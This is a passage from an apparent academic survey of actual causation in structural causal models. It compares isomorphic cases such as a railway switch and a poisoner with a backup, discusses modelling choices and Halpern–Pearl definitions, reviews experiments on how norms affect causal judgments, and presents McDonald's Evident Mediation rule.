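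No test that uses only variables, equations and actual values can both count F = 1 as a cause here and obey that principle. Swapping the two values of F and exchanging L with R leaves the equations unchanged, so the model with F = 1 is isomorphic to the model with F = 0. A test of this kind that counts F = 1 as a cause in the first model must also count F = 0 as a cause in the second. This result is awkward for the poisoning even without the comparison to the railway. If Assassin holds back and Backup poisons the coffee, it is natural to say that Backup killed Victim, and odd to say that Assassin's holding back did. Some of that oddness may come from general doubts about whether omissions can be causes.

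Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, reach a similar conclusion about a lamp that lights whichever of two circuits a switch selects. They argue that any definition that rejects switches as causes must also reject preempting causes when the model is this coarse. Their own definition allows a test to fix only variables that the candidate cause does not affect. The switch affects both circuits, so there is nothing to fix and the switch is not a cause. The poisoning model has the same structure, so Assassin is not a cause either. To recover the verdict that a preempting cause is a cause, they propose adding variables that trace how it produces the effect, or describing the effect in more detail.

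The same problem arises outside railways and circuits. In the earlier model of Hitchcock's terrorist, R and K stand for a push with the right and the left hand. Let D be 1 if the dog bites. If the terrorist uses the left hand only when the right fails, then R := 1 − D and K := 1 − R, and the bite fails both path tests because K responds to whatever happens to R. If the terrorist instead uses the left hand in direct response to the bite, then K := D, the model is the same as the railway's, and the bite passes. It is hard to believe that the bite causes the explosion in the second version but not in the first.

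### One variable for the tracks

Halpern and Pearl noticed that the verdict on the flip depends on how the model represents the tracks. A model can replace L and R with a single variable K, which is 1 if the train goes left and 0 if it goes right, so that K := F. The only path from F to T then runs through K, with no other variable to hold fixed. The train arrives whatever F is, so the flip is not a cause in this model.

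They do not regard this sensitivity as a defect. On their view, a model with two track variables depicts two independent mechanisms that can fail separately. If the right track were out of order, it would matter whether the engineer flipped the switch, so the flip is a cause. A model with one track variable cannot represent this failure. They also rule out the setting L = R = 1, since one train cannot take both tracks.

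If K has only two values, the train always arrives. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) points out that the equation for arrival then reduces to T = 1, and repairs the model by giving K a third value for a train that takes neither track, for example because it breaks down. The train arrives unless K has that value. The flip is still not a cause, because F only moves the train between left and right. *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (2024) adds a separate variable for the breakdown. Its method identifies the absence of a breakdown and the track taken as causes of the arrival, but never the switch.

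A third value for the switch has a different effect from a third value for the track. Suppose the switch also has a neutral position that strands the train, or can send the train down a third route that never rejoins the others. Then some change in F would stop the train from arriving, so F's actual value is a but-for cause, however K is defined. *Embracing Background Knowledge in the Analysis of Actual Causality* criticizes most accounts because small elaborations like these force them to use a new model or give completely different answers.

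Hall answered Halpern and Pearl with a nine-valued variable, which is enough to record the state of both tracks if each can be, say, carrying the train, empty but usable, or out of order. The flip changes this variable from "left usable, right carrying the train" to "left carrying the train, right usable". The train arrives in both cases, so the flip is not a cause. Including values for every combination of track failures is therefore not enough to make the flip a cause.

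Halpern and Pearl could reply that a model should let us disable one track and then ask what difference the switch would make. A model with a single variable for both tracks doesn't allow this, because fixing the state of the right track also fixes the state of the left. This difference between the models doesn't show which one to use when asking what caused the train's arrival.

Merging the variables in the poisoning case also removes Assassin as a cause. Let K be 1 if the poison in the coffee is Assassin's and 0 if it is Backup's. Victim dies either way, and Assassin's act fails every test for causation. Merging therefore distinguishes the two cases only if there is a reason to merge the variables in the railway case but not in the poisoning.

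In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) propose that the values of a single variable should exclude one another. They consider a variable that is 1 if Suzy's rock hits a bottle and 0 if Billy's does. With this variable, the shattering never depends on Suzy's throw. They object to it because both rocks might hit the bottle, or neither might. By this rule, the poisoning needs two variables, because Assassin and Backup could both poison the coffee. A train cannot be on two tracks at once, so the railway can be modeled with one variable that has a value for "neither". The rule doesn't refer to norms or defaults, and it gives the verdicts that most people want in both stories.

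### Variables for blocked tracks

Halpern and Hitchcock themselves recommend a different model. They agree that L and R are a poor choice, because the two are not independent, but they want to represent the possibility that a track is unusable. They therefore replace L and R with LB and RB, which are 1 if something blocks the left or the right track:

F = 1, LB = 0, RB = 0, T := max(min(F, 1 − LB), min(1 − F, 1 − RB))

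All the combinations of values now make sense. The flip fails the strict path test because that test holds RB at 0, and the train then arrives by either track. It passes the permissive test and the 2005 definition because the train's arrival would depend on the flip if the right track were blocked. Halpern and Hitchcock add that defaults could prevent this result. Halpern reports that the flip is not a cause under the 2015 definition. It is still part of one, because changing F and RB together stops the train and changing either alone does not.

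The verdicts follow the same pattern as for two rocks that hit a window together. With the left track clear, LB is 0 and T equals max(F, 1 − RB), where F and 1 − RB are both 1. The flip corresponds to Billy's throw and the clear right track to Suzy's, or, in the coffee story, to the unneeded antidote and the absence of poison. In this model, the engineer has guarded the train against a blockage that isn't there. Adding the new variables has replaced one isomorphic pair with another.

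Halpern also reports a problem that Schumacher raised about the case where both tracks are blocked and the train fails to arrive. If the right track were clear, the train would still fail to arrive with the flip but would arrive without it. The 2005 definition therefore counts the flip as a cause of the failure, even though with both tracks blocked the train could not have arrived either way. The 2015 definition again counts the flip as only part of a cause.

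The same equation appears in Spohn's circuit with a switch and two batteries, where the switch position corresponds to F and each battery to a clear track. Yet Halpern writes that the 2005 definition makes the position of this switch a cause of the light "as we would hope". If that verdict is correct, and the flip is not a cause of the arrival, then the circuit and the railway are themselves an isomorphic pair with different verdicts. Halpern adds variables for the two ways the bulb can light, but these correspond to L and R, so they do not distinguish the circuit from the railway. In the railway model with all four variables, the equations are L := min(F, 1 − LB), R := min(1 − F, 1 − RB) and T := max(L, R). Holding R at 0 in this model makes the flip a cause on every test except but-for dependence.

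The verdicts on the flip, derived from the equations, are as follows.

| Variables in the model besides F and T | Strict path | Permissive path | Updated (2005) | Modified (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L and R, one for each track | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| K, for the track the train takes | no | no | no | no |
| LB and RB, for blocked tracks | no | yes | yes | part of a cause |
| LB and RB together with L and R | yes | yes | yes | yes |

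Each of these models also fits the poisoning. One can replace LB and RB with variables for whether Assassin's poison is a dud and whether Backup's is. Assassin's act then receives the same causal verdict as the flip in each model.

### One vial of poison

A more promising addition is the train itself. Let B be 1 if a train approaches and 0 if none does:

B = 1, F = 1, L := BF, R := B(1 − F), T := max(L, R)

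Both routes to the arrival now depend on B. In the poisoning as told above, Assassin and Backup each have their own poison, so emptying one vial leaves the other full, and nothing in the story corresponds to the train. The flip is still a cause, because with B at 1 and R held at 0, setting F to 0 stops the train from arriving. As with the antidote that prompts a poisoning, the larger model distinguishes the stories but does not change the verdict, and making use of the difference would require a new test.

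A small change to the poisoning rules out that possibility. In this version, constructed as an illustration, there is only one vial. Assassin tips it into the coffee, and Backup would have done so if Assassin had not. Let B be 1 if the vial contains poison, F be 1 if Assassin tips it, L be 1 if poison enters the coffee from Assassin's hand, R be 1 if poison enters from Backup's hand, and T be 1 if Victim dies.

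| B | F | L | R | T | The railway | The vial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | The train goes left and arrives (actual) | Assassin poisons the coffee: Victim dies (actual) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The train goes right and arrives | Backup poisons the coffee: Victim dies |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The switch points left, but there is no train | Assassin tips an empty vial: Victim lives |
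| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The switch points right, but there is no train | Backup tips an empty vial: Victim lives |

Interventions on L and R also match. Setting R to 0 when F is 0 stops the train on the right-hand track in the railway story and makes Backup spill the vial in the poisoning story. Setting both L and R to 1 puts one train on two tracks in the first story and pours the whole of one vial twice in the second. A modeller who rules out the first case has the same reason to rule out the second.

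The verdicts still seem to differ. Assassin poured the poison that killed Victim, and it would be strange to deny that this caused the death just because Backup would otherwise have poured the same vial. Nobody appears to think that Assassin's act is less of a cause when there is one vial instead of two.

The argument for merging variables only in the railway story also fails when there is a single vial. It relied on both poisoners being able to act, whereas a train can take only one track, but only one person can empty the vial. A variable K that is 0 for neither, 1 for left or Assassin, and 2 for right or Backup satisfies Halpern and Hitchcock's rule equally well in both stories, with K := B(2 − F) and T := min(K, 1). The flip and Assassin's act are both causes if we keep the variables separate in both stories, and neither is a cause if we merge them in both.

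### What the difference might be

The stories may differ in how finely we describe their effects. The train arrives exactly as it would have anyway, but some details of a death usually depend on who the killer is. Lewis's later theory defines causation by how the details of one event influence those of another. Hitchcock notes that, on this theory, a killer with a backup is a cause of the death because its precise time and manner depend on the killer's shot.

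There can be little of this difference in the vial case, since the poison and the dose are the same whoever pours. We can also suppose that Backup would have poured at the same moment. Halpern and Pearl give an independent reason for doubt with an example in which Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's would have, so Joe cannot drink a cocktail from it on Tuesday night. If Suzy had not thrown, Joe would have gone without the drink at the same time and in the same way, but her throw still seems to be a cause of his going without it.

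Building the manner into the effect, as Lee and Bareinboim suggest for preemption, doesn't help either. Assassin's act is a but-for cause of death at Assassin's hand, and the flip is a but-for cause of arrival by the left track. Lewis was willing to infer from this kind of result that the act also causes the death or the arrival itself. He argued that if one player's move makes the other win in one way instead of another, the move caused the victory. This would make the flip a cause of the arrival and remove the conflict. Halpern and Pearl call the inference unjustified. Heavy rain in April may delay a forest fire until June and so cause there to be a fire in June, but it doesn't follow that the rain caused the fire.

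The train and the poison both have a last stage that is the same for either route, so this feature does not distinguish the two cases. Once the tracks rejoin, the train covers the same ground whichever way it came, and the poison follows a common course once it is in the coffee. Suzy's and Billy's rocks, by contrast, travel separately all the way to the window. One can represent the shared stage by adding a variable M := max(L, R), with T := M, to both models. M stands for the train's being on the final stretch in one and the coffee's being poisonous in the other, and the models remain isomorphic.

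Agency looks like a more plausible explanation of the different verdicts, because Assassin intends the death and the engineer need not care whether the train arrives. We can test this with two cases that involve no agents. Suppose that a single tank supplies two pumps, each with its own pipe to a bath. The first pump runs and fills the bath, but if it had not run, a controller would have started the second. In the other case, water is already flowing from a tank to a bath, and a valve sends it through the left pipe instead of the right. Let B be 1 if the tank has water, F be 1 if the first pump runs (in the first case) or the valve points left (in the second), L and R be 1 if water flows through the respective pipes, and T be 1 if the bath fills. Both cases then have the same equations as the railway, yet the first pump seems to be a cause of the bath's filling and the position of the valve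 does not.

Intention doesn't change the verdict on the valve either. Suppose poison is already flowing towards Victim's coffee through the right-hand pipe, and someone who wants Victim dead diverts it into the left-hand pipe, which leads to the same cup. This person seems no more a cause of the death than the engineer is of the train's arrival.

The pump and Assassin both set something going, while the valve and the engineer redirect something already on its way. *Enablers and Inhibitors in Causal Justifications of Logic Programs* (2016) draws a related distinction. It represents the railway by rules, one of which puts the train on a given track if a train comes and the switch does not point the other way. In that rule, the train produces its own presence on the track, and the switch position only enables the rule to apply. If the rule instead lists the switch position beside the train as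 a producing condition, the train takes the same track in the same circumstances, but the switch helps to produce its presence there. The choice between the rules captures the difference between the engineer and Assassin, and the equations L := BF and R := B(1 − F) are the same for both.

A defender of extra variables could add a variable V for whether the train is moving when it reaches the switch, but this need not distinguish the two cases. A stationary train would take neither track, so L := BVF and R := BV(1 − F). If the two pumps run on one power supply, a variable for whether the power is on enters their equations in the same way.

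## Experiments on the verdicts

The verdicts compared so far come from philosophers. Psychologists and experimental philosophers have put similar questions to people with little or no training in philosophy. Most of their experiments concern how rules and habits affect the use of the word "cause". In the best-known one, participants gave different causal verdicts on two people in a single story, although both have the same role in the causal model.

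### The professor and the assistant

In 2008 Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser published a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them. Professors are supposed to buy their own, but they take pens too, despite repeated reminders. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later that day the receptionist needs to write down an important message, but no pens are left. People agreed much more strongly that Professor Smith caused the problem than that the assistant did.

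The early evidence was thin. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012) point out in *Two types of typicality* that one of the first two studies of the pens had only 18 participants. But the effect has held up. In *Cause, ‘Cause’, and Norm*, Schwenkler and Sievers gave a modified version to 126 people, 55 of whom failed a comprehension check. The other 71 rated their agreement with "Professor Smith caused the problem" from 1 to 7. The mean rating was 5.32 when the rule forbade professors to take pens and 3.70 when it allowed them to.

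Sytsma and colleagues also removed the rule and found no significant difference between the ratings for the professor and the assistant among 183 participants. So the difference that appears when the rule is present comes from the rule, not from the professor's rank or status as the only named character.

Knobe had earlier described a similar case with computers. Lauren and Jane log in to a system that crashes if two people use it at once. Company policy permits Lauren to log in but not Jane. In *Following the FAD*, Livengood, Sytsma and Rose asked 72 people to rate on the same scale whether each woman caused the crash. The mean ratings were 2.42 for Lauren and 5.21 for Jane. When separate groups rated the two women, the means were 2.41 and 4.94, so the difference does not depend on inviting people to compare them.

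### Two verdicts within one model

Let P be 1 if the professor takes a pen, A be 1 if the assistant takes one, and E be 1 if the receptionist runs out. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, assume that the shortage needs both:

P = 1, A = 1, E := min(P, A)

Swapping P and A maps the model onto itself, so a purely structural test must treat the two acts alike, just as it must treat Assassin's restraint and the antidote alike. Both acts are causes under all five tests. Each is a but-for cause, because one pen would have remained if that act had not occurred.

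There is only one story here, so nobody can object that the model suits one story and not the other. One can still argue that the model leaves something out. The story leaves open whether the receptionist had exactly two pens, and Sytsma and colleagues note that several hours pass before she needs one, during which other people might have taken pens. They removed the delay from the story in two later studies. The computer case avoids the problem because the two log-ins happen together and the story specifies what makes the system crash.

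### Adding a variable for the rule

The professor and the assistant take pens from the desk in the same way, and each leaves the receptionist with one fewer pen. Their actions do not differ by an intermediate step such as neutralization.

The obvious thing to add is the rule. Let R be 1 if the department forbids professors to take pens, and let D be 1 if Professor Smith disregards such rules. Since Smith wants a pen, the model becomes:

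R = 1, D = 1, A = 1, P := max(1 − R, D), E := min(P, A)

The rule affects whether Smith takes a pen, but not whether two missing pens leave the desk empty. The equation for E is unchanged, so both acts are still but-for causes.

The enlarged model is no longer symmetrical, because P depends on other variables and A does not. A new test could use that difference, but it would give wrong verdicts in other cases. Suppose that anyone may take pens. Let R be 1 if it is raining and D be 1 if Smith has an umbrella. Smith walks over and takes a pen unless it is raining and Smith has no umbrella. The equations and actual values are the same as in the model with the rule, yet nobody would call Smith more of a cause than the assistant for having walked through the rain. A test that counted the professor who ignored the rule as more of a cause would also have to count the professor with the umbrella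 as more of a cause.

Livengood and colleagues considered a different addition, a variable for the state of the mainframe. The system crashes only if both women log in and the mainframe cannot cope with two users. Adding this variable also leaves the verdicts unchanged, since the crash still depends on each log-in.

### Unwatered flowers and a falling bottle

Omissions produce the same kind of conflict. Some flowers die because nobody waters them. They would have lived if the gardener had watered them, and also if the Queen of England had. With G and Q for watering by the gardener and the Queen, and F for the flowers' survival, the model is:

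G = 0, Q = 0, F := max(G, Q)

The flowers' death depends on each failure to water them, but philosophers tend to name only the gardener as a cause. Swapping G and Q again maps the model onto itself. If 1 stands for not watering and for dying, the equation becomes the minimum of two variables that are both 1, so the model is the same as the one for the pens.

Blanchard and Schaffer, in a passage quoted in Fischer's *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, reply that an apt model has no variable for the Queen, since nobody takes seriously the possibility that she would water the flowers. Even if that rule works for the flowers, it does not help with the pens, because an assistant leaving the pens alone is an ordinary possibility.

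The same model also fits a case of double prevention, in which one event stops something that would have prevented the effect. Mike knocks over a bottle, Jack is about to catch it, and Peter gets in Jack's way. The contents spill. According to *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention*, most people would think that Mike caused the spill to a greater degree than Peter. Let M be 1 if Mike knocks the bottle, P be 1 if Peter interferes, J be 1 if Jack catches it, and S be 1 if there is a spill:

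M = 1, P = 1, J := M(1 − P), S := M(1 − J)

Without J, the equation reduces to S := min(M, P), and Mike and Peter are interchangeable. Adding J reveals a difference between them, because Mike's act affects the spill both directly and through Jack, while Peter's affects it only by stopping the catch. People may be responding to this difference, which has nothing to do with rules. However, it does not determine the verdict by itself, because all five tests count both acts as causes in the larger model. It also cannot explain every difference in people's judgments, since the same work reports that norms moderate them.

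### When either event is enough

If the professor is rated higher simply for doing something wrong, the effect should not depend on whether the outcome needed both people. Icard and colleagues tested this with stories in which Suzy always follows the rules and Billy follows them only in some versions. In one story, they are in a room with a motion detector, and Billy either is or is not supposed to be there. The detector goes off only if it detects two people in some versions, while one person is enough in others, which makes those versions cases of symmetric overdetermination.

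In the first experiment, 480 people were recruited online, and the answers of the 426 who passed the comprehension checks were kept. Each person read one version of one of four stories and rated, from 1 to 7, whether Billy caused the outcome. A second experiment, with 370 people after exclusions, replaced broken rules with unlikely events.

| What is abnormal | The outcome needs | Mean rating if abnormal | Mean rating if normal |
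|---|---|---|---|
| Billy breaks a rule | both events | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Billy breaks a rule | either event | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| The event is unlikely | both events | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| The event is unlikely | either event | 3.89 | 4.67 |

Abnormality raises the rating when both events are needed and lowers it when either is enough. The authors had predicted the reversal from a formula for causal strength. Let p, between 0 and 1, be how readily people imagine the event happening, which is higher for normal events. The strength of the event as a cause is:

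(1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency

Necessity is 1 if the outcome would fail without the event, with the other event held fixed as it actually was, and 0 otherwise. Sufficiency is the chance that the event would bring about the outcome if the other event were not held fixed. The variable q measures how readily people imagine the other event. When both events are needed, necessity is 1 and sufficiency is q, so the strength is 1 − p + pq. When either event is enough, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1, so the strength is p.

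Suppose p is 0.2 for the professor's forbidden act and 0.8 for the assistant's. If both acts are needed, the professor's strength is 0.96 and the assistant's is 0.36. If one missing pen were enough to cause the problem, their strengths would be 0.2 and 0.8, making the assistant the stronger cause. In both versions, the two people have the same place in the equations, so the difference between their strengths comes entirely from p and q.

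The formula also implies that when both events are needed, making one abnormal should raise its rating more if the other is abnormal too. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues tested this in *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*.

Nappo expected most competent speakers to accept the premise that each of two overdetermining events is a cause. The ratings support this only weakly. In the stories where either event was enough and everything was normal, the means were 4.18 and 4.67, only a little above the midpoint of the scale. This fits the view of the philosophers who thought intuitions about overdetermination were unsettled. The ratings don't refute the premise either. People rated whether "Billy caused" the outcome, which may suggest that he did it alone, whereas the premise says only that his act was *a* cause. In the first experiment, a rule-abiding Billy got an even lower mean, 3.37,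 when the outcome could not have happened without him.

None of the experiments by Icard, Livengood, Sytsma and their colleagues compares the rocks with the unneeded antidote, a short circuit with early preemption, or a railway switch with a poisoner who has a backup. Comparing the rocks with the antidote would be especially informative. In the model they share, Z := max(X, Y), either event is enough for the outcome, so under the formula the causal strength of Y equals its normality. Throwing rocks at windows is unusual and against the rules, while a bodyguard who adds antidote every morning does something usual and permitted. Applied directly to the two stories, the formula makes the antidote a stronger cause of survival than Billy's throw is of the shattering, the reverse of what philosophers say. Icard and colleagues leave prevention for later work, and an extended formula might give a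 different result, but for now the measured effect of normality does not explain the best-known isomorphic pair.

### Whether the ratings are about causation

A defender of purely structural tests can say that the assistant is a cause of the shortage and that people avoid saying so because it sounds like an accusation. Livengood and colleagues tested several versions of this reply on the story of Lauren and Jane. To test whether people ignore Lauren because the unstable mainframe is more salient, they also made the one-user limit part of the mainframe's design.

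| Version of the story or question | Participants | Lauren | Jane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy forbids Jane to log in | 72 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| The same, with a system designed for one user | 52 | 2.08 | 5.44 |
| The same as the original, but asking about each woman's action | 48 | 2.52 | 5.56 |
| No policy | 71 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| No policy, with a system designed for one user | 66 | 3.18 | 3.23 |
| No policy, asking about each woman's action | 43 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

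Neither redesigning the system nor asking about actions instead of people removed the difference. Removing the policy did, but people then denied that either woman caused the crash, which is not what a structural test would predict. If blame had merely hidden people's belief that both women caused it, that belief should have reappeared once nobody was to blame. The policy seems to raise Jane's rating and leave Lauren's about where it was.

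Livengood and colleagues got an even more surprising result with a simpler story, which left out Jane and specified that the system would crash if anyone logged in. Lauren logged in, and it crashed. When the story didn't mention a policy or how often anyone logs in, mean agreement that Lauren caused the crash was only 2.70. Mean agreement rose to 5.56 when the same people then learned that the log-in was against the rules.

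The model here is L = 1, C := L, with L for the log-in and C for the crash, and every test counts the log-in as a cause. The formula for causal strength also fails to match the ratings. Lauren's log-in is necessary and sufficient for the crash, so its strength is 1, the highest possible value, whatever its normality. A theory that matched these ratings would have to deny causation in about the simplest case of dependence there is. More plausibly, people took the question to be partly about responsibility. The wording also matters, since another group gave the sentence "the system crashed because Lauren logged in" a mean rating of 4.03.

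Schwenkler and Sievers found a similar contrast in the pen story. Their version says that Professor Smith went to look for a pen but not that Smith took one, so participants had to infer it. The rule strongly affected agreement that Smith caused the problem, but it had no significant effect on agreement that Smith took a pen (the means were 5.97 when taking one was allowed and 5.82 when it was not). Because taking a pen is also a way of making something happen, they conclude that the rule affects a particular use of the word "cause", which assigns responsibility for a bad result, and not causal judgment in general. They concede that the two sentences also differ in that the shortage needed both people, whereas Smith could take a pen without the assistant. *Demoralizing causation* (Danks, Rose and Machery, 2014) supports their conclusion with experiments in which moral considerations did not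 seem to influence some kinds of causal thinking.

The main evidence against explaining everything by blame is the reversal that Icard and colleagues found. When either person's action was enough to produce the outcome, people rated Billy as less of a cause if he broke a rule, although breaking it can hardly have made him less blameworthy. Their preferred explanation follows *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009), which argues that norms affect which alternatives people think relevant, and that people judge causes by considering those alternatives. *Cause and Burn* describes a supporting result from 2015, in which the norm's effect on whether people agreed that Smith caused the problem in the pen story was mediated by their judgments about whether things would have been different if he had not taken a pen. But Icard and colleagues allow that blame may also play some part. In their one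 story with a good outcome, breaking a rule raised Billy's rating less than in the other stories, perhaps because people are reluctant to credit wrongdoers with good results.

The evidence on unusual behaviour is harder to reconcile. Sytsma and colleagues varied whether taking pens was typical of professors or assistants as a group, and found no effect. Personal habit did have an effect, but contrary to the usual account, people were more inclined to call someone a cause if that person took pens regularly than if they rarely did. When Smith took a pen out of character and against the rules, while the assistant took one habitually and with permission, the assistant got the higher rating. Sytsma and colleagues explain this by responsibility, since a person who habitually takes pens makes a shortage more likely. Part of the conflict with the second experiment by Icard and colleagues may come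 from differences in what the characters can foresee. Kirfel and Lagnado, in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, describe agents' knowledge as an often neglected factor and control for it in their experiments.

These results make the pen case weaker evidence for the argument from isomorphism than it first appears. One can say that the professor and the assistant both caused the shortage, and that people name the professor because the professor is the one to hold responsible. Replacing "cause" with a more specific verb, as Schwenkler and Sievers do, removes the contrast between the professor and the assistant, since each took a pen. But in the antidote case, the contrast between poisoned and harmless coffee remains, because the antidote neutralizes something only in the poisoned coffee, regardless of who deserves praise for adding it.

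### People who disagree about one case

Participants' ratings vary a good deal around the averages, with standard deviations between about 1.5 and 2.3 on a seven-point scale in most of these studies. Some of the disagreement follows people's moral views. Icard and colleagues cite a 2008 study of abortion and euthanasia in which people with opposing moral judgments also gave opposing causal judgments about those who performed the acts.

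Halpern and Hitchcock regard disagreement over causal verdicts as a deeper problem than isomorphism. No single verdict on the neighbour who does not water the flowers can match every philosopher's view of omissions, even if the philosophers all accept the same equations. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that these philosophers disagree about which possibilities are more normal.

Fischer does not think this accurately describes the dispute. Moore, who denies that omissions are causes, is unlikely to think that absences are always more normal than events. People normally breathe, for example, and the law sometimes requires them to help others. The disputants may also not share a model, since someone who regards the neighbour's omission as irrelevant may leave it out of theirs. Fischer therefore grants that Blanchard and Schaffer can answer both this argument and the argument from isomorphic pairs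 by revising the models.

Fischer instead argues about how people *should* represent their disagreements. Suppose one person's model contains a variable X and another's does not. The second person may think X makes no difference to the outcome, or may accept that it does but regard any change in X as out of the question. The smaller model does not show which view that person holds. If both people include X and label its values as default or deviant, they can separate a factual dispute about whether the outcome depends on X from a dispute about norms.

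Fischer's example is the rise in migrant deaths in the central Mediterranean between 2015 and 2016. Frontex, the European border agency, argued that rescue missions near Libya encouraged smugglers to organize more crossings in worse boats. In Fischer's reconstruction, rescue missions (S) raise the number and danger of crossings (C), which raises deaths (D), but they also lower D directly. The research group Forensic Oceanography replied that other factors, such as the supply of seaworthy boats and the conduct of Libyan militias, explained the rise in C. It also treated rescue at sea as the normal state of affairs, which European governments had abandoned at the end of 2014.

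A model with all these variables lets both sides ask whether C depends on S. It also stops either side from settling the matter by leaving a variable out, for instance by omitting S because an end to rescues seems unthinkable. But much of this benefit comes from including the variables rather than from the labels. Fischer reads Forensic Oceanography as mainly disputing that C depends on S, which is a disagreement about the equations. The labels record a further disagreement, over whether rescue or its absence should count as the starting point. Someone who thinks causation is only dependence can accept the labels as a record of what each side considers normal, without using them to determine what caused the deaths.

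## Rules for deciding which variables a model must include

Each variable added so far has had a separate justification. The model of the coffee story needs a variable for neutralization because the antidote had no poison to neutralize, and the model of the street story needs one for arrest because police stop thieves by arresting them. A critic can reply that the modeller knew which verdict the model should give and looked for a variable that would produce it.

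Halpern proves a theorem that makes this charge harder to dismiss. The 2001 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition wrongly counts loading a gun that nobody fires as a cause of death, and the 2005 version does not. Halpern shows that whenever the 2001 version counts a single event as a cause and the 2005 version does not, one can add variables, keeping all the original dependences, so that the 2001 version no longer counts the event as a cause.

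The modeller can remove an unwanted cause mechanically. For each witness, the modeller adds a variable that is 1 exactly when the supposed cause occurs and the off-path variables take the witness's values. The modeller then adjusts the equation for the effect so that the witness fails. In the gun example, the new variable is 1 if A loads, B shoots and C does not. A more natural variable would record whether B fires the gun that A loaded, whatever C does. Halpern finds the artificial variable strange, but it removes the unwanted cause just as well, so getting the right verdict is poor evidence that a variable belongs in the model.

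### Blanchard and Schaffer's requirements

In a survey of the field, McDonald reports general agreement on three conditions. A variable's values must be mutually exclusive, they must cover all the alternatives, and different variables must represent distinct events. These conditions can rule out a variable, but none of them requires a model to include one.

According to McDonald, Blanchard and Schaffer turn Hitchcock's remark about capturing a situation's essential structure into a requirement on models. McDonald calls this requirement Essential Structure.

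They also require Stability, which means that adding variables should not overturn a model's verdicts. Stability gives a reason to include the neutralization variable N without appealing to essences, since adding N overturns the verdict on the antidote. But it gives the same reason to include O, the variable for whether Billy's rock is the only one to hit the window, since adding O overturns the verdict on Billy's throw. The smaller models of both stories are therefore unstable. McDonald notes that few philosophers expect Stability to stand on its own, and that it should follow from some other condition.

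A variable's values must also be serious possibilities, and they must describe things by their intrinsic features, those a thing has regardless of what else exists. The first requirement keeps the Queen out of the model of the unwatered flowers. McDonald points out that if our interests determine which possibilities are serious, our interests also help determine what causes what. Many people who reject norms and defaults do so to avoid that result.

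Blanchard and Schaffer concede that the idea behind Essential Structure, that one should not use impoverished models, is vague. McDonald objects that until someone specifies which structure is essential, a modeller can only consult the causal intuitions that the theory was meant to illuminate.

### Evident Mediation

McDonald's replacement relies on the distinction between full and partial mediators, which also separated the break-in variable from the arrest variable in the street story. A full mediator replaces the earlier variable in an equation, while a partial mediator appears alongside it. Suppose Suzy alone throws a rock at a window. If X represents her throw and Z the shattering, the equation is Z := X. If we add W for whether her rock hits, the equations become W := X and Z := W, so W fully mediates. In the coffee story, N only partially mediates, because Z := max(X, N) still contains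 X.

A model can safely omit full mediators. It has to omit most of them, because a model is finite and there may be infinitely many events between a throw and a shattering.

Partial mediators matter because of a kind of dependence that McDonald calls de facto. Suppose that Billy is Suzy's backup. In a model that contains only Suzy's throw and the window's shattering, the shattering does not depend on her throw, since the window shatters whether or not she throws. But if we hold fixed that Billy does not throw, the shattering does depend on her throw. In general, an effect depends de facto on a cause when it depends on the cause only with some third event held fixed, and that third event itself depends outright on the cause. McDonald calls the third event an anchoring event. Here it is Billy's not throwing, which depends on Suzy's throw. A background condition, such as the window's being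 made of glass, does not qualify, because it does not depend on her throw.

The path tests detect de facto dependence by holding off-path variables fixed, and they cannot hold an event fixed if the model has no variable for it. McDonald therefore proposes a rule called Evident Mediation:

For any two variables X and Z in a model, the model must include every event whose variable would partially mediate between X and Z, provided that the enlarged model would still be accurate.

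A model is accurate if its variables meet the three agreed conditions, its actual values are correct, and the counterfactuals that follow from its equations are true.

Cases other than the coffee story also support the rule. When Billy is a backup thrower, the rule requires a variable for his throw, which makes Suzy's throw a cause. When both children throw and Suzy's rock arrives first, it requires a variable for whether Billy's rock hits, which stops his throw from being a cause. Philosophers already used both variables, and the rule gives a common reason for including them. Because the rule adds a cause in the first case and removes one in the second, it is not just a way to eliminate unwanted causes.

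### How much the rule demands

McDonald argues that Evident Mediation would not make simple models enormous, because what a model must include depends on what it already contains. Suppose Bodyguard adds no antidote, and the model has variables only for Assassin's action (X) and Victim's survival. The model does not need a variable for neutralization (N), because without antidote there would be no neutralization whatever Assassin did, so N would not depend on X. If the modeller adds a variable for the antidote, N becomes a partial mediator and the rule requires it.

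McDonald's rule similarly does not require a variable for everything that might have gone wrong. Suppose a player strikes the cue ball, and the 8-ball drops into a pocket. Something could have blocked the cue ball, or it could have exploded or dissolved. The rule requires a variable for blocking only if the model already has a variable for whether some obstacle is present. If nothing nearby could block the ball, whether a blocking occurs does not depend on the shot, so a variable for blocking would not be a mediator.

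In a harder case, the gravity of Billy's rock keeps Suzy's on course. If time is dense, the two rocks influence each other at infinitely many moments, and no finite model could represent them all. McDonald answers that representing this influence would take at least two new variables, one for each rock's location, but the rule requires a variable only if it would partially mediate when added alone. One may then apply the rule again to the enlarged model.

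This answer may not work. The distance between the rocks at a given moment is a single quantity that depends on whether Suzy throws and may affect whether her rock hits. If it partially mediates between the two, so does the distance at every other moment, and the model must again include infinitely many variables.

The other main worry is how anyone could know that a model satisfies the rule. McDonald suggests checking whether the model omits an obvious partial mediator and whether its verdicts match our intuitions about causes. The second check looks circular if the aim is to analyse causation without presupposing it. McDonald replies that a model satisfies the rule if no partially mediating event is missing. That condition does not refer to causal intuitions, even if we use them as evidence that an event is missing.

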